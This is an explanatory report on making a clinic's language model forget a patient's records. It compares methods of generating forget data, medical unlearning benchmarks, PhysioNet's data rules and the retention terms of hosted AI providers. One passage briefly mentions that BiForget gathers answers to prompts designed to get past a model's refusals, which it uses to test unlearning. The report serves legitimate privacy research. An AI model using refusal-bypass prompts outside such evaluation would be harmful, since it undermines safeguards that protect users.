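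None of these experiments used confidential records. Varied questions would probably help with records too, since their benefit depends on how the target model stores and loses facts. But the success of a pipeline that starts from a topic name does not carry over to records, because the generator has never seen the patient's notes.

A generator's wider knowledge can be a disadvantage. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, trained a model on some of the TOFU facts about 20 invented authors and withheld others. They applied gradient ascent with two forget sets, one containing only facts the model had learned and the other adding an equal number of facts it had never seen.

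After 60 steps, the model's average probability for the facts it was meant to forget was about the same with both forget sets, at 0.31 and 0.29. But its probability for correct answers about other authors, originally 0.995, fell to 0.66 with the accurate set and 0.41 with the set padded with unfamiliar facts.

Leaving facts out caused a different failure. When the forget set was accurate but incomplete, the probability the model assigned to omitted facts it had learned about the same 20 authors fell only to 0.62. That is hardly lower than the figure for unrelated authors, so Kim and colleagues conclude that forgetting some facts about a person did not make the model forget the others.

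Carol Dunmore's forget set therefore has to cover everything the clinic's model learned about her and avoid details it never learned. A hosted generator can reword the clinic's list of facts but can't add any that are missing.

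## Generating forget data without an outside provider

The Westmere Clinic can reword its list of facts about Carol Dunmore with the target model itself or with an open-weight model on its own computers, and some unlearning methods need no forget set at all. These options keep the prompts inside the clinic only if the target model runs there too. If the clinic had fine-tuned its model on a provider's platform, every prompt to that model would pass through the provider. Several published methods also call a hosted model at one step, which the clinic would have to replace.

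### The target model as its own generator

In BiForget, a system that Xu and colleagues released in January 2026, the target model writes the whole forget set, given only the name of the subject to remove. The model first lists characters, concepts and other points that belong to the subject. The program then puts each point into fixed templates, such as a request to explain a character's significance in two or three sentences, and discards any of the model's answers that stray from the subject. GPT-5 wrote the templates in advance and was not used again.

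A second stage looks for material that ordinary questions miss. It collects 1,000 answers to prompts designed to get past the model's refusals. It also has the model write up to 1,000 question-and-answer pairs and keeps those to which the model assigns an unusually high probability, a sign of memorised text. Adding both methods improved the unlearned model's score from −24.5 to −15.1 on a test for remaining traces of the Harry Potter books, where zero is ideal.

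BiForget stops writing about a subject when new text no longer adds variety. An encoder turns each of the $n$ texts into a vector $h_i$, and the program computes the average distance between all pairs:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(\Omega)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(h_i,h_j)\big)$$

If this average changes by less than 0.001 between two checks, the program moves on to the probes. The rule detects repetition but not facts that never came up. The Harry Potter set took about five hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. It has 4,122 passages of 128 tokens, compared with 20,806 in a set made with Zhu and colleagues' textbook method.

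The smaller set often worked better. Llama 3 answered 71% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly before unlearning. With the ELM method, that fell to 29% after training on its own text, 60% after the textbook set and 32% after the expert set. With RMU, the figures were 27%, 33% and 28% in the same order, and the model's own text damaged its general knowledge least. Zhu and colleagues had measured 49% rather than 33% for Llama 3 with RMU and textbook data, so the training settings evidently matter a lot too.

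On Harry Potter, the differences in forgetting were small, but unlearning with the model's own text preserved more of its other abilities. With NPO and an added penalty for drifting from the original model, the utility score was 20.8 for the model's own text and 9.3 for the textbook set. Both scores are poor compared with the 74.5 of a retrained model.

Using the target model to generate forget data works less well when the model has little knowledge of the subject. Llama 3 answered only 47% of the cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning, and the expert set caused more forgetting than the model's own text with all three unlearning methods. ELM, for example, reduced accuracy to 27% with the expert set and 34% with the model's own text. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited knowledge of the subject, which restricts what it can write.

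For single facts, BiForget only rewords existing statements. It prompts the target model to present each one from another perspective or in another style without changing the meaning. The clinic would still have to supply the facts about Dunmore, but only to its own model.

Xu and colleagues tested this on TOFU's invented authors using forget quality, a p-value from a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one never trained on those authors. A high value means the test detects no significant difference between the two models, and researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as a success. The table shows how forget quality changed when BiForget's rewordings replaced TOFU's original questions. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain loss, and OBLIVIATE is an earlier method from the same group.

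| Unlearning method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 → 0.14 | 0.00 → 0.07 | 0.00 → 0.06 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.00 → 0.06 |
| NPO | 0.27 → 0.33 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.00 → 0.07 | 0.00 → 0.07 |
| OBLIVIATE | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.05 → 0.21 | 0.81 → 0.82 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the jump from 0.08 to 0.92, but it is an outlier. The other fourteen gains range from 0.01 to 0.16. The jump also comes from the two-author test, which has only 40 original questions, and p-values from small samples can vary widely. The more dependable finding is that every combination passed 0.05 with the rewordings, though often barely. Gradient ascent passed for 10 and 20 authors only by leaving the model almost useless.

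### Whether a model's own text fits better

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer the target model as generator. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of the original text to be forgotten and $q$ the distribution of the synthetic text. If similar texts produce similar gradients, then

$$\lVert g(q)-g(p_f)\rVert \;\le\; L\,W_1(q,p_f)$$

Here $g$ is the average gradient over a distribution, $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change from one text to another, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how much one collection of texts must change to match the other. The target model learned from the original text, so Xu and colleagues expect its output to be closer to that text than an outside model's output would be. They conclude that the average gradient over the target model's output will also be closer to the ideal gradient.

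This doesn't follow. The closeness of the model's output is an assumption, since a model can learn a fact from a clinical note without being able to write like the note. A smaller upper limit on the error also doesn't guarantee a smaller error. For example, if the limits are 5 and 8, the actual errors could be 4 and 2.

The experiments are also mixed. Xu and colleagues compared generators only on the relevance of their text, not on the resulting unlearning. When Zhu and colleagues swapped generators, Llama 3 did worst with biosecurity text it had generated itself.

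Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Reveal and Release*. Their program searches for instructions that draw out what a model has learned. It scores the output of many candidate instructions for relevance to the target and for difference from the text it has already collected. A small neural network learns which instructions score well and guides the search. They used the method to make Llama 3 forget how to produce toxic text and how to write code. They also used it to make the model forget how to recognise people's names in a passage, but with a fixed prompt instead of the search.

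They then compared the model's own text with existing datasets, adjusting the strength of unlearning so that both caused about the same amount of forgetting. For toxicity, the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 7.2 to 7.8 with its own text and to 10.4 with the existing data. For name recognition, the average score on the other categories, such as places and dates, fell from about 0.46 to 0.28 with the model's own text and to 0.23 with the existing data.

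Self-generated text did less damage, but these targets are skills, which show in a model's output whenever it uses them. A patient's diagnosis is a single fact that may appear only in answer to the right question. The search also needs an automatic score for relevance. Xie and colleagues measured toxicity with Google's Perspective API, a hosted service, so a clinic would need a local tool that scores text for facts about patients.

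### Starting from a name

Kim and colleagues apply the same idea to personal facts. They call a mismatch between the forget set and what the model has learned forget-set misalignment. Their method, CONFS, tries to avoid both omitted and unfamiliar facts by asking the target model what it has learned about a person:

1. The target model receives only the person's name and lists everything it can recall. The program repeats this five times.
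2. A second model breaks the answers into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Dunmore, diagnosis, acute intermittent porphyria".
3. The target model answers follow-up questions about some of the values. If it has named an author's book, for instance, the program asks for the year of publication.
4. The second model turns every fact into one or two questions.
5. The target model answers each question five times, and the program drops any question whose answers too often contradict the original one.

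For 20 TOFU authors, the final check reduced the CONFS set from 757 questions to 300. Gradient ascent on those 300 questions lowered the average probability of the true answers about these authors from 0.99 to 0.37. Training on TOFU's own 400 questions lowered it further, to 0.30, but also reduced the probability of correct answers about other authors to 0.33, compared with 0.62 after training on the CONFS set. The CONFS set's smaller size may explain part of that difference.

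The memory-graph method MAGE (*From Anchors to Supervision*, April 2026) also starts from a name, which is safer to send and easier to check than the data to be removed. Li, Zhang and colleagues designed it partly because current practice requires people to submit that data. Someone could intercept the submission, and a malicious requester could include other people's data or hide material that sabotages the model.

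MAGE prompts the target model about the person ten times and counts the names and other specific terms in the answers. Suppose "porphyria" appears in six answers about Dunmore, "Dr Stubbs" in four and "Boston" in one. At the 30% threshold that Li and colleagues used for TOFU, MAGE keeps "porphyria" and "Dr Stubbs" and discards "Boston" as noise. It then prompts the model about Dunmore in connection with Dr Stubbs and repeats the process, building a graph of linked terms. Finally, it follows paths through the graph and has the model write a question for each link, such as "Which patient did Dr Stubbs treat for porphyria?"

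The answer to every such question is the person's name. Peleg and colleagues found that a model can forget a fact in one direction and still reveal it in the other, so the clinic would have to add direct questions about Dunmore's diagnosis and treatment.

For two TOFU authors, MAGE's questions gave a forget quality of 0.05 with gradient ascent and 0.10 with NPO. TOFU's own questions gave 0.17 with both. Simply asking the model to write questions and answers about the authors gave 0.03 and 0.05, respectively. MAGE needs few prompts for obscure people, about 14 rounds of ten per author, compared with 88 rounds for a celebrity.

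For eight real celebrities, MAGE with NPO caused slightly more forgetting than a forget set that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia pages. The score for recalled facts fell from 0.68 to 0.33 with MAGE and to 0.37 with the Wikipedia set. But with MAGE, knowledge of closely related people and topics also fell from 0.69 to 0.40, and the score on a general trivia test fell from 0.41 to 0.17, which is too much damage for a model that doctors use.

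Li and colleagues also varied the share of factually correct statements in the forget set from 0% to 100%, and the results barely changed. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar facts do harm. The results probably differ because MAGE's false statements came from the target model, whereas Kim and colleagues introduced theirs from outside. If so, forget data needs to match what the model would say, even when that is wrong. A false claim about Dunmore that her clinic's model repeats consistently should be removed as well.

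### Facts that prompting misses

A model does not list everything it has learned about a person when asked. CONFS recovered only 38% of the facts about the TOFU authors. A question got no credit for covering half of a two-part fact, and Kim and colleagues found that more than half of the missed facts were at least partly covered. Even so, up to three facts in ten may have been missing entirely. Also, more than half of the questions in the set matched no true fact.

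MAGE builds its graph from names and similar terms. In Li and colleagues' check, it recovered birthplaces, birth years, awards and book titles but missed gender and parents' occupations. For a patient, it might find the doctor and the drug but miss a symptom that the note describes in ordinary words.

Real patients' notes could be harder still. The TOFU models had learned the authors' details almost perfectly, but a clinic's model may have learned only fragments of Dunmore's notes, which could appear in answer to a specific question but not in a general list. The model may also refuse a general request for a patient's details and still complete a sentence that contains them. BiForget uses probes to address that problem for subjects, but its procedure for single facts does not include these probes.

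Kim and colleagues designed their method for developers who no longer have the training data, but the clinic still has the note and can check the target model's answers against it. Its engineers can list the facts in the note, ask the model about each one several times and in several ways, and build the forget set from those it reproduces. They can then use the CONFS prompts to look for anything the model produces that is not in the note, such as a false detail or an inference.

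### A local open-weight model

The target model may be good at recalling facts but bad at writing questions, especially if the clinic fine-tuned a small model for a narrow task. A separate local model can write the questions instead. The best hosted models still outperform the best open-weight ones, but this matters less when the engineers supply the facts and the generator only has to rephrase them.

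In CONFS, a second model sees every fact that the target model reveals. Kim and colleagues normally used GPT-4o as the second model, so a clinic that copied their setup would send Dunmore's diagnosis to OpenAI. They also tested two small open-weight models in that role and measured how well each forget set matched the true facts, using F1, which combines the share of facts recovered with the share of questions that are correct. GPT-4o scored 0.40, Qwen2.5-7B 0.38 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.37. Simpler methods of drawing out facts scored 0.12 and 0.20, so the procedure mattered much more than the choice of model.

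All three of these models are from 2024, and the test doesn't cover every task in the pipeline. A stronger generator may be better at following a long list of rules or detecting that a question about hemin reveals porphyria. The clinic can check this safely by writing a note about an invented patient, giving it to both a hosted and a local model, and comparing the questions they generate.

Memory is the main hardware constraint. At the usual 16-bit precision, a model's weights take up about two gigabytes per billion parameters, so a seven-billion-parameter model needs 14 GB plus working space. CONFS peaked at about 20 GB, which fits on a 24 GB graphics card. Li and colleagues ran all their unlearning on RTX 4090s, high-end gaming cards of that size. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and even at 8-bit precision its weights alone take up about 671 GB, enough to fill almost five of the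 141 GB H200 processors that Kim and colleagues used.

For most hospitals, then, the practical choice is a small or medium-sized model. A hospital that can unlearn its own model can also run a generator of the same size, because adjusting a model takes at least as much memory as running it. The process is also quick. CONFS needed about four minutes per person, so a hundred deletion requests would take less than seven hours.

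Even with a local generator, the prompts and logs contain facts about Dunmore, so the clinic has to delete them along with the forget set.

### Unlearning without a forget set

Even a local forget set requires the clinic to keep Dunmore's data after she has asked for it to be deleted. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, point out that this prolongs her exposure. They write the risk at time $t$ as $\mathcal{R}(t)=\mathcal{R}_D(t)+\mathcal{R}_M(t)$, where $\mathcal{R}_D(t)$ is the risk that someone gets into the stored dataset and $\mathcal{R}_M(t)$ is the risk that someone extracts the data from the model. Both risks accumulate over time. Organisations often process deletion requests in batches, so the data may remain in storage for months.

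One proposal, partially-blind unlearning, uses the trained model, the retain set and some information saved during training, without access to the forget set. The clinic could then delete Dunmore's notes from its training data immediately. The benefit is smaller if the clinic has to keep her medical record for other reasons, since it would delete only the training copy.

Their algorithm, RELOAD, saves a gradient. At the end of training, the developer computes how the total loss over all the training data, $D$, would change with each of the model's weights, and stores the results. After a deletion, the developer makes the same calculation for the remaining data, $D_r$. Losses add up across examples, so the difference is the gradient of the deleted data, $D_f$:

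$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(D_f)=\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(D)-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(D_r)$$

If the stored gradient for one weight is 0.2 and the remaining notes give −0.5, the deleted notes must have contributed 0.7. RELOAD takes one gradient-ascent step in this direction. It can't take a second, because the stored gradient is valid only for the original weights.

One step is not enough to remove the data's influence, so RELOAD also resets some weights to new starting values. It chooses them by a ratio, the "knowledge value":

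$$KV_k=\frac{|\nabla_{\theta_k}\mathcal{L}(D_f)|+\epsilon}{|\nabla_{\theta_k}\mathcal{L}(D)|+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A low value for weight $k$ means that changing the weight would hardly alter the loss on the deleted data. Newatia and colleagues take this as a sign that training has fitted the weight closely to that data. RELOAD resets the weights with the lowest values, then fine-tunes the model on the retain set to repair it.

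RELOAD's main results are for image classifiers. After it removed a random tenth of CIFAR-100, a standard image collection, the model's accuracy on the deleted images was within 0.3 percentage points of a retrained model's. The closest other method in the main comparison was 13 points away, even though it had direct access to the deleted images. On the easier CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on the remaining images came about as close to the retrained model (1.5 points away) as RELOAD did (1.8 points), and RELOAD took about a quarter of the time of retraining.

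The developer must have saved the gradient before the deletion request arrives, and it takes up as much space as the model. The method also needs the full retain set. The saved gradient might reveal something about the deleted data. Newatia and colleagues argue that existing attacks recover little from a gradient summed over a whole dataset. This is less reassuring for a single deletion, because anyone who has the model, the stored gradient and the retain set can subtract the retain set's gradient and isolate the gradient of one patient's notes.

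These requirements are impractical for large language models, so for those Newatia and colleagues use a version that replaces the saved gradient with prompts about the target, such as "Who is Harry Potter?". It applies gradient ascent to the text that the model generates in response, which is in effect a small forget set. The prompts also reveal whose data the clinic is removing, so this version offers weaker privacy, as Newatia and colleagues acknowledge.

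In the experiments, this version also sent the target model's answers to Claude 3.5 Haiku through Anthropic's API, to turn them into prompts that would draw out more information. A clinic that ran the code unchanged would send Anthropic any information about Dunmore in its model's answers. The clinic could use a local model for this step, but the experiments don't show how well that would work.

When unlearning two TOFU authors, the language-model version raised forget quality from 0.003 to 0.40 and slightly improved the model's general performance. Unlearning took eight minutes for a Llama 2 model on one GPU. With 10 or 20 authors, the model forgot them but did not recover its other abilities. Newatia and colleagues suspect that their repair set, which was limited to 195 examples, was too small. They suggest using at least as many repair examples as there are prompts about the target.

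*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports that training a model on its own text, generated without any topic or question, reduced its word-for-word recall of training data and improved its abilities. This method needs even less information because nobody has to specify what the model should forget, so the clinic would not have to store or send anything about a patient. For the same reason, the clinic could not direct the method at Dunmore's notes or rely on it to fulfil her request.

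## Patient records as forget data: experiments and data use agreements

Most of the evidence so far comes from novels, public events and invented people. Some medical research also avoids patient records. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026), for example, uses public collections of medical questions. But a few groups have trained models on real patient records and then tried to make the models unlearn some of those records. Their experiments are the closest published parallels to Carol Dunmore's request.

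### Questions from published case notes

*AMNESIA* used a hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, to process all 8,820 patient notes and write eight question-answer pairs about each. The notes come from PMC-Patients, a public collection of de-identified case notes from journal articles. Four of the questions are about facts, such as a laboratory result or a treatment, and four require connecting at least two findings. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, sorted the patients into 11 disease groups using only the titles of the notes.

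These notes were already public, so sending them to OpenAI disclosed almost nothing new. At a clinic, the same design would disclose a great deal, mostly about patients who had not asked for their data to be deleted. The retain set needs questions as well as the forget set, so GPT-5-nano processed every patient's notes. In the smallest test, the target model had to forget 441 patients and retain the other 8,379.

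GPT-5-mini and two open-weight models, MedGemma-27B and Qwen3-32B, then checked 1,000 of the questions. Each judge received the full note and decided whether the question made clinical sense and the answer followed from the note. A majority vote accepted 97.6%, more than any single judge, because the judges seldom rejected the same questions. GPT-5-mini accepted 95.2%, MedGemma 95.7% and Qwen 97.0%. Since the open-weight models' rates were similar to GPT-5-mini's, a clinic could probably run this check locally. The check does not measure coverage, and eight correct questions can still miss most of a 716-token note.

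### How much the model forgot

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the notes and on six of the eight questions about each patient, and kept the other two for testing. They tried four unlearning methods, with both notes and questions in the forget set. A forgetting score near 0 means the unlearned model's answers still match the true ones, and a score near 1 means they have almost nothing in common. A utility score, also between 0 and 1, measures how well the model answers questions about the retained patients.

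RMU and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the model, hardly worked when the patients to be forgotten were chosen at random. Their forgetting scores stayed below 0.15 whether the forget set held 5% or 25% of the patients. KL-Min, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain set, had a forgetting score above 0.9, but its utility score was about zero because the model had begun to repeat tokens.

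*AMNESIA* also measures how many medical terms survive unlearning. A program lists disease-related keywords $k_i$ from the note, the question and the true answer, and gives each one a weight $s_i$ for relevance and frequency. The leakage score of an answer $y$ is the weighted share of keywords that appear in it:

$$\mathrm{LS}(y)=\frac{\sum_i s_i\,\mathbb{1}[k_i\in y]}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Suppose Dunmore's keywords were "porphyria" (weight 1.1), "hemin" (1.1) and "abdominal pain" (0.8). An answer that mentioned only porphyria would score 1.1/3.0, or 37%. Rewordings such as "a disorder of haem production" don't count towards the score, and a model can raise its score just by repeating the question.

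For random patients, RMU and SimNPO leaked about 14% of the keywords on factual questions and usually about 25% on reasoning questions. Even a complete answer would not contain every keyword, so these figures don't mean that the model had forgotten the rest. They do cast doubt on *AMNESIA*'s claim that gradient difference balances forgetting and utility for forget sets of up to 15%. With a 5% forget set, gradient difference leaked 14.3% of the keywords on factual questions, the same as RMU and SimNPO, which had barely forgotten anything. With a 20% forget set, it collapsed, as KL-Min did.

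The held-back questions tested whether the models had forgotten the notes or only the questions they were trained to forget. For random patients, forgetting scores on the new questions were only about 0.2. *AMNESIA* concludes that the models had forgotten specific questions, but that the notes remained accessible through other questions. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The models unlearned with RMU and SimNPO had barely forgotten the training questions either. Even before unlearning, the model scored only about 0.2 on new reasoning questions, compared with 0.95 on those it had trained on, so it had little knowledge that these questions could measure.

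The fine-tuning prompts also included the patient's note before each question. If the test prompts did too, the model could have read some answers in the note instead of recalling them, which would make the unlearning look less effective than it was.

Forgetting worked better when the patients shared a disease, but it reduced utility for the remaining patients with that disease. RMU's forgetting score rose from below 0.2 when 441 cancer patients were removed to about 0.6 when 2,205 were, while utility for the remaining cancer patients fell from about 0.83 to 0.37. Utility for patients with other diseases stayed at 0.90 or higher. The largest test removed all but 464 of the 2,669 cancer patients, which is more like deleting a whole department's records than answering individual requests. No test removed just one patient, which is what Dunmore's clinic has to do.

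### Hospital records from MIMIC

MIMIC is a family of datasets of patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The records are de-identified, but researchers can get them only after completing a training course and signing a data use agreement. Two unlearning benchmarks use MIMIC records, but their forget sets are very different.

For *MedForget*, Wu, Patil and colleagues (2025) chose 64 patients with chest X-rays and compiled 3,840 questions about their images and radiology reports. They used DeepSeek-V3 to write the questions about the reports, reword them for testing and judge the unlearned model's answers. They say they chose it for its efficiency and accuracy with medical text. *MedForget* does not specify whether they ran DeepSeek-V3 on their own computers or through an API, so it is unclear whether the hospital's text went to an outside company.

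The target model was Lingshu-7B, a medical model that handles images and text. The researchers tried to make it forget 16 of the 64 patients, and the table shows the results. The generation score combines factual accuracy, as rated by DeepSeek-V3, with overlap in wording. MANU switches off neurons associated with the forget set. CHIP, the researchers' own method, removes the components of the weights that distinguish the forgotten patients from similar ones.

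| Method | Generation score: forget | Generation score: retain | Blanks filled correctly: forget | Blanks filled correctly: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.8 | 99.7 | 100% | 100% |
| MANU | 40.0 | 44.8 | 82% | 80% |
| Gradient difference | 39.5 | 46.5 | 95% | 97% |
| KL-Min | 43.2 | 51.5 | 97% | 99% |
| NPO | 44.8 | 50.7 | 98% | 100% |
| CHIP | 39.0 | 48.1 | 70% | 76% |

None of the five methods separated the patients the model should have forgotten from those it should have remembered well. All five roughly halved the generation score for the patients it should have remembered, and the widest gap between the two groups was nine points. After three of the methods, the model could still fill in at least 95% of the blanks about the patients it should have forgotten.

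Wu, Patil and colleagues also tried to recover report text by adding the names of the study, patient and institution to the prompt. Models scored between 38 and 49 on this test after unlearning only single report sections or visits, and between 33 and 42 after unlearning whole patients or institutions. For Dunmore, this is a reason to use a forget set that covers her whole record rather than a single admission.

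*REMEDI* (Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues, 2026) did not need a model to generate forget data. Its target models, BioBERT and BioLinkBERT, predict from a discharge summary which of ten common conditions the patient has. The forget set consists of summaries with their diagnosis codes, so nothing has to leave the researchers' computers.

In one test, Sharma and colleagues removed 64 of the 30,257 training records. Plain gradient ascent reduced BioLinkBERT's F1 score (a measure of correct predictions) on new patients from 0.60 to 0.07. The score was 0.62 with SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its original outputs on the forget set but not on the retain set, and 0.63 for a model retrained without the records. They consider SCRUB the best of the four methods they tried.

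Their privacy test doesn't establish that SCRUB removed anything, because it could hardly detect the forgotten records even before unlearning. In the test, a classifier uses the model's loss on each record to tell forgotten records from ones the model never saw. If its accuracy is $a$, the privacy score is $2\,|a-0.5|$, so guessing gives 0 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The original model scored 0.03, which puts the classifier within 1.5 percentage points of guessing, and the unlearned model scored 0.02. The unlearned model even predicted the forgotten patients' diagnoses slightly better than the original, at 0.67 compared with 0.63.

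A list of words can also replace generated questions. Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs*, fine-tuned small BERT and GPT-2 models on hospital discharge summaries and then made them forget a list of identifiers. Their method resets half the neurons in the last layer and retrains the model on the same text, without training it to predict any word on the list. After a single pass, the models reproduced far fewer identifiers. The method could make the clinic's model forget Dunmore's name, but the rest of her history would remain. Adding "porphyria" to the list would weaken the model's use of that word for every patient.

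### PhysioNet's rules for online models

Researchers get MIMIC from PhysioNet, a medical data repository based at MIT. In its Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement, they promise, "I will not share access to PhysioNet restricted data with anyone else." They also agree to use the data only for scientific research and not to try to identify patients. These obligations continue after the agreement ends.

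The agreement does not mention language models, so PhysioNet has published separate guidance on them. The current version, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), interprets the agreement as prohibiting "sharing access to the data with third parties, including sending it through APIs" and strongly recommends local models.

The same notice nevertheless sets conditions for using cloud services and APIs. Researchers must first check that the provider will not store the data, train models on it or let people read it. PhysioNet warns that a provider's promise of zero retention may not be enough because of internal logging or caching, and that policies can change without notice. Researchers must not use a service if they cannot fully verify how it handles data.

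These two parts of the notice are hard to reconcile, since every call to an outside company's API sends data to that company, whatever the settings. PhysioNet probably means to bar ordinary API accounts but tolerate services with all three protections, at the researcher's own risk. A cautious team would use a local model or ask PhysioNet for written confirmation.

PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) contained the same prohibition but suggested using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service (with an opt-out from human review), Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini on Vertex AI or Anthropic's Claude. The 2025 notice names no services, and PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026), which runs to 7 November, contains no replacement for that notice. A team that still relies on the 2023 list is therefore following outdated advice.

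Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), researchers should also treat datasets and models derived from MIMIC as sensitive, and share them only on PhysioNet under the original agreement. A forget set written from MIMIC reports is a derived dataset, so generating the questions locally and then sending them to a hosted judge would probably raise the same problem as sending the reports.

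So de-identifying patient records does not settle whether they may be sent to a hosted model. The notes in *AMNESIA* and MIMIC are all de-identified, but *AMNESIA*'s are public and MIMIC's come with a contract. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, largely stops applying to records that meet its de-identification standards, but the contract still binds whoever signed it. If *MedForget* ran DeepSeek-V3 locally, it did not share the reports with a third party. If it used an API, compliance depended on the provider's settings. The Westmere Clinic would also have to check another hospital's terms before sending that hospital's de-identified notes to a provider, if it had trained its model partly on them.

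### Certain disclosure and uncertain forgetting

Sending Dunmore's note to a hosted generator is certain to disclose it, and it is much less certain that the resulting questions will make the clinic's model forget her. In *AMNESIA*, the unlearning methods either barely made the model forget random patients or ruined it. In *MedForget*, they damaged the model's knowledge of patients it should have remembered nearly as much as its knowledge of those it should have forgotten. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found, using invented personal data, that someone with access to a model's weights may be able to recover an answer the model has stopped giving. *AMNESIA* warns that relying on the methods it tested to fulfil deletion requests would create "a false sense of privacy compliance".

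Better questions might improve these results. *AMNESIA*'s target model was trained on only six questions per patient, all written by one of OpenAI's smallest models. The generation prompt did not ask for rewordings or reversed versions. When Peleg and colleagues used the broader SUITE data, NPO leaked far fewer facts about the Challenger disaster. A similar improvement for patient records would make the forget set much more valuable.

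That is a strong argument for varied questions, but it only weakly supports using a hosted generator, because a local model can also reword and reverse questions from the clinic's list of facts. Variety also wouldn't help every method, as RMU's results with SUITE showed. More questions about Dunmore might further damage what the model has learned about other porphyria patients.

None of these experiments on patient records compared a small question set with a more varied one, so the gain from more variety is unknown. The clinic can measure it without disclosing anything about a real patient. Its engineers can fine-tune a copy of the model on notes about invented patients, then try to make it forget one of those patients, once with a locally written forget set and once with a set from a hosted model. If the local set works as well, the clinic has no reason to send Dunmore's note to the hosted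 model.

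## What providers keep, and what their contracts promise

If a hosted generator writes a clearly better forget set, the Westmere Clinic has to find out what the provider would do with Carol Dunmore's note. That depends on the account, the model and the API feature. The main providers also changed their terms repeatedly in 2026.

### Where copies of a prompt remain

The prompt travels encrypted, but it has to be decrypted before the model can process it. A subcontractor may do this for the provider. For example, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its US and European addresses within the chosen region. The model then writes its answer, and automated classifiers check the exchange for signs of misuse.

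Several copies can remain after the answer goes back to the clinic. The best known is in the abuse-monitoring log, which can hold the prompt, the answer and the classifiers' results. As of 6 November 2026, OpenAI keeps this log for up to 30 days by default.

A cache stores the intermediate numbers a model computes from a prompt, so the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. Caching is useful for generating forget sets because twenty requests for questions may all begin with the same note. OpenAI may keep the cached numbers on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, as of 30 October 2026, Google caches data in memory for up to 24 hours and, for some models, writes derived data to disk when memory is full. Both kinds of caching are on by default, but customers can turn them off.

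Some features have to store content. OpenAI's Responses API, one of its two main interfaces for text, saves responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns this off. Uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set.

The clinic may also be keeping a copy without realising it. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, standard Gemini API calls are logged by default in the customer's own account for projects created since 26 October 2026. To honour Dunmore's request, the clinic would have to delete those logs too.

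### Flagged prompts and human review

Provider employees mostly see only what classifiers flag. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026 for its most capable models, bars staff from reading stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Under Google's *Additional usage policies* for the Gemini API, authorised employees may assess flagged prompts and answers.

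Flagging a prompt can greatly extend how long a provider stores it. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic keeps flagged prompts and answers for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven.

Some harmless forget-set prompts could look like misuse, most obviously a request for textbook chapters on biological threats. Anthropic also watches for attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, and a program that asks for hundreds of rewordings of a question about a patient's overdose might look like such an attack.

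### The same model under different terms

A doctor who pastes Dunmore's note into a personal chatbot account does so under the provider's consumer terms. As of October 2025, Anthropic kept consumer chats for up to five years if the user had allowed training on them. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) let the company use unpaid users' prompts to improve its products and let human reviewers read them, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Google told unpaid users not to submit confidential information.

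On paid API accounts, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not train models on prompts unless the customer agrees. But a customer can agree by accident, because under Google's *Data Logging and Sharing*, sharing logged prompts as feedback allows Google to train on them.

The table shows the default storage for abuse monitoring on paid API accounts. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises not to store prompts and answers after responding. The Google Cloud rows come from Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

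| Service | Stored by default | How to avoid it | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | ZDR or a similar exemption, with OpenAI's approval | 6 November 2026 |
| Anthropic API, most models | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | ZDR, by agreement with Anthropic | 4 December 2026 |
| Anthropic API, Claude Fable and Mythos | Prompts and answers, 30 days | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, or special permission | 4 December 2026 |
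| Gemini Developer API | Prompts and answers, 55 days | ZDR for a project, with Google's approval | Undated |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | A negotiated Master Agreement | 23 November 2026 |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, on Google Cloud | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | ZDR for some models, if the model's developer approves | 23 November 2026 |

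Anthropic's documents are not entirely consistent about how long conversations are kept. In *API and data retention*, the company generally commits to not retaining conversations by default, except with Fable and Mythos, but its standard policy allows retention for 30 days with every model. Without a written agreement, the clinic should assume 30 days.

### Models sold through cloud companies

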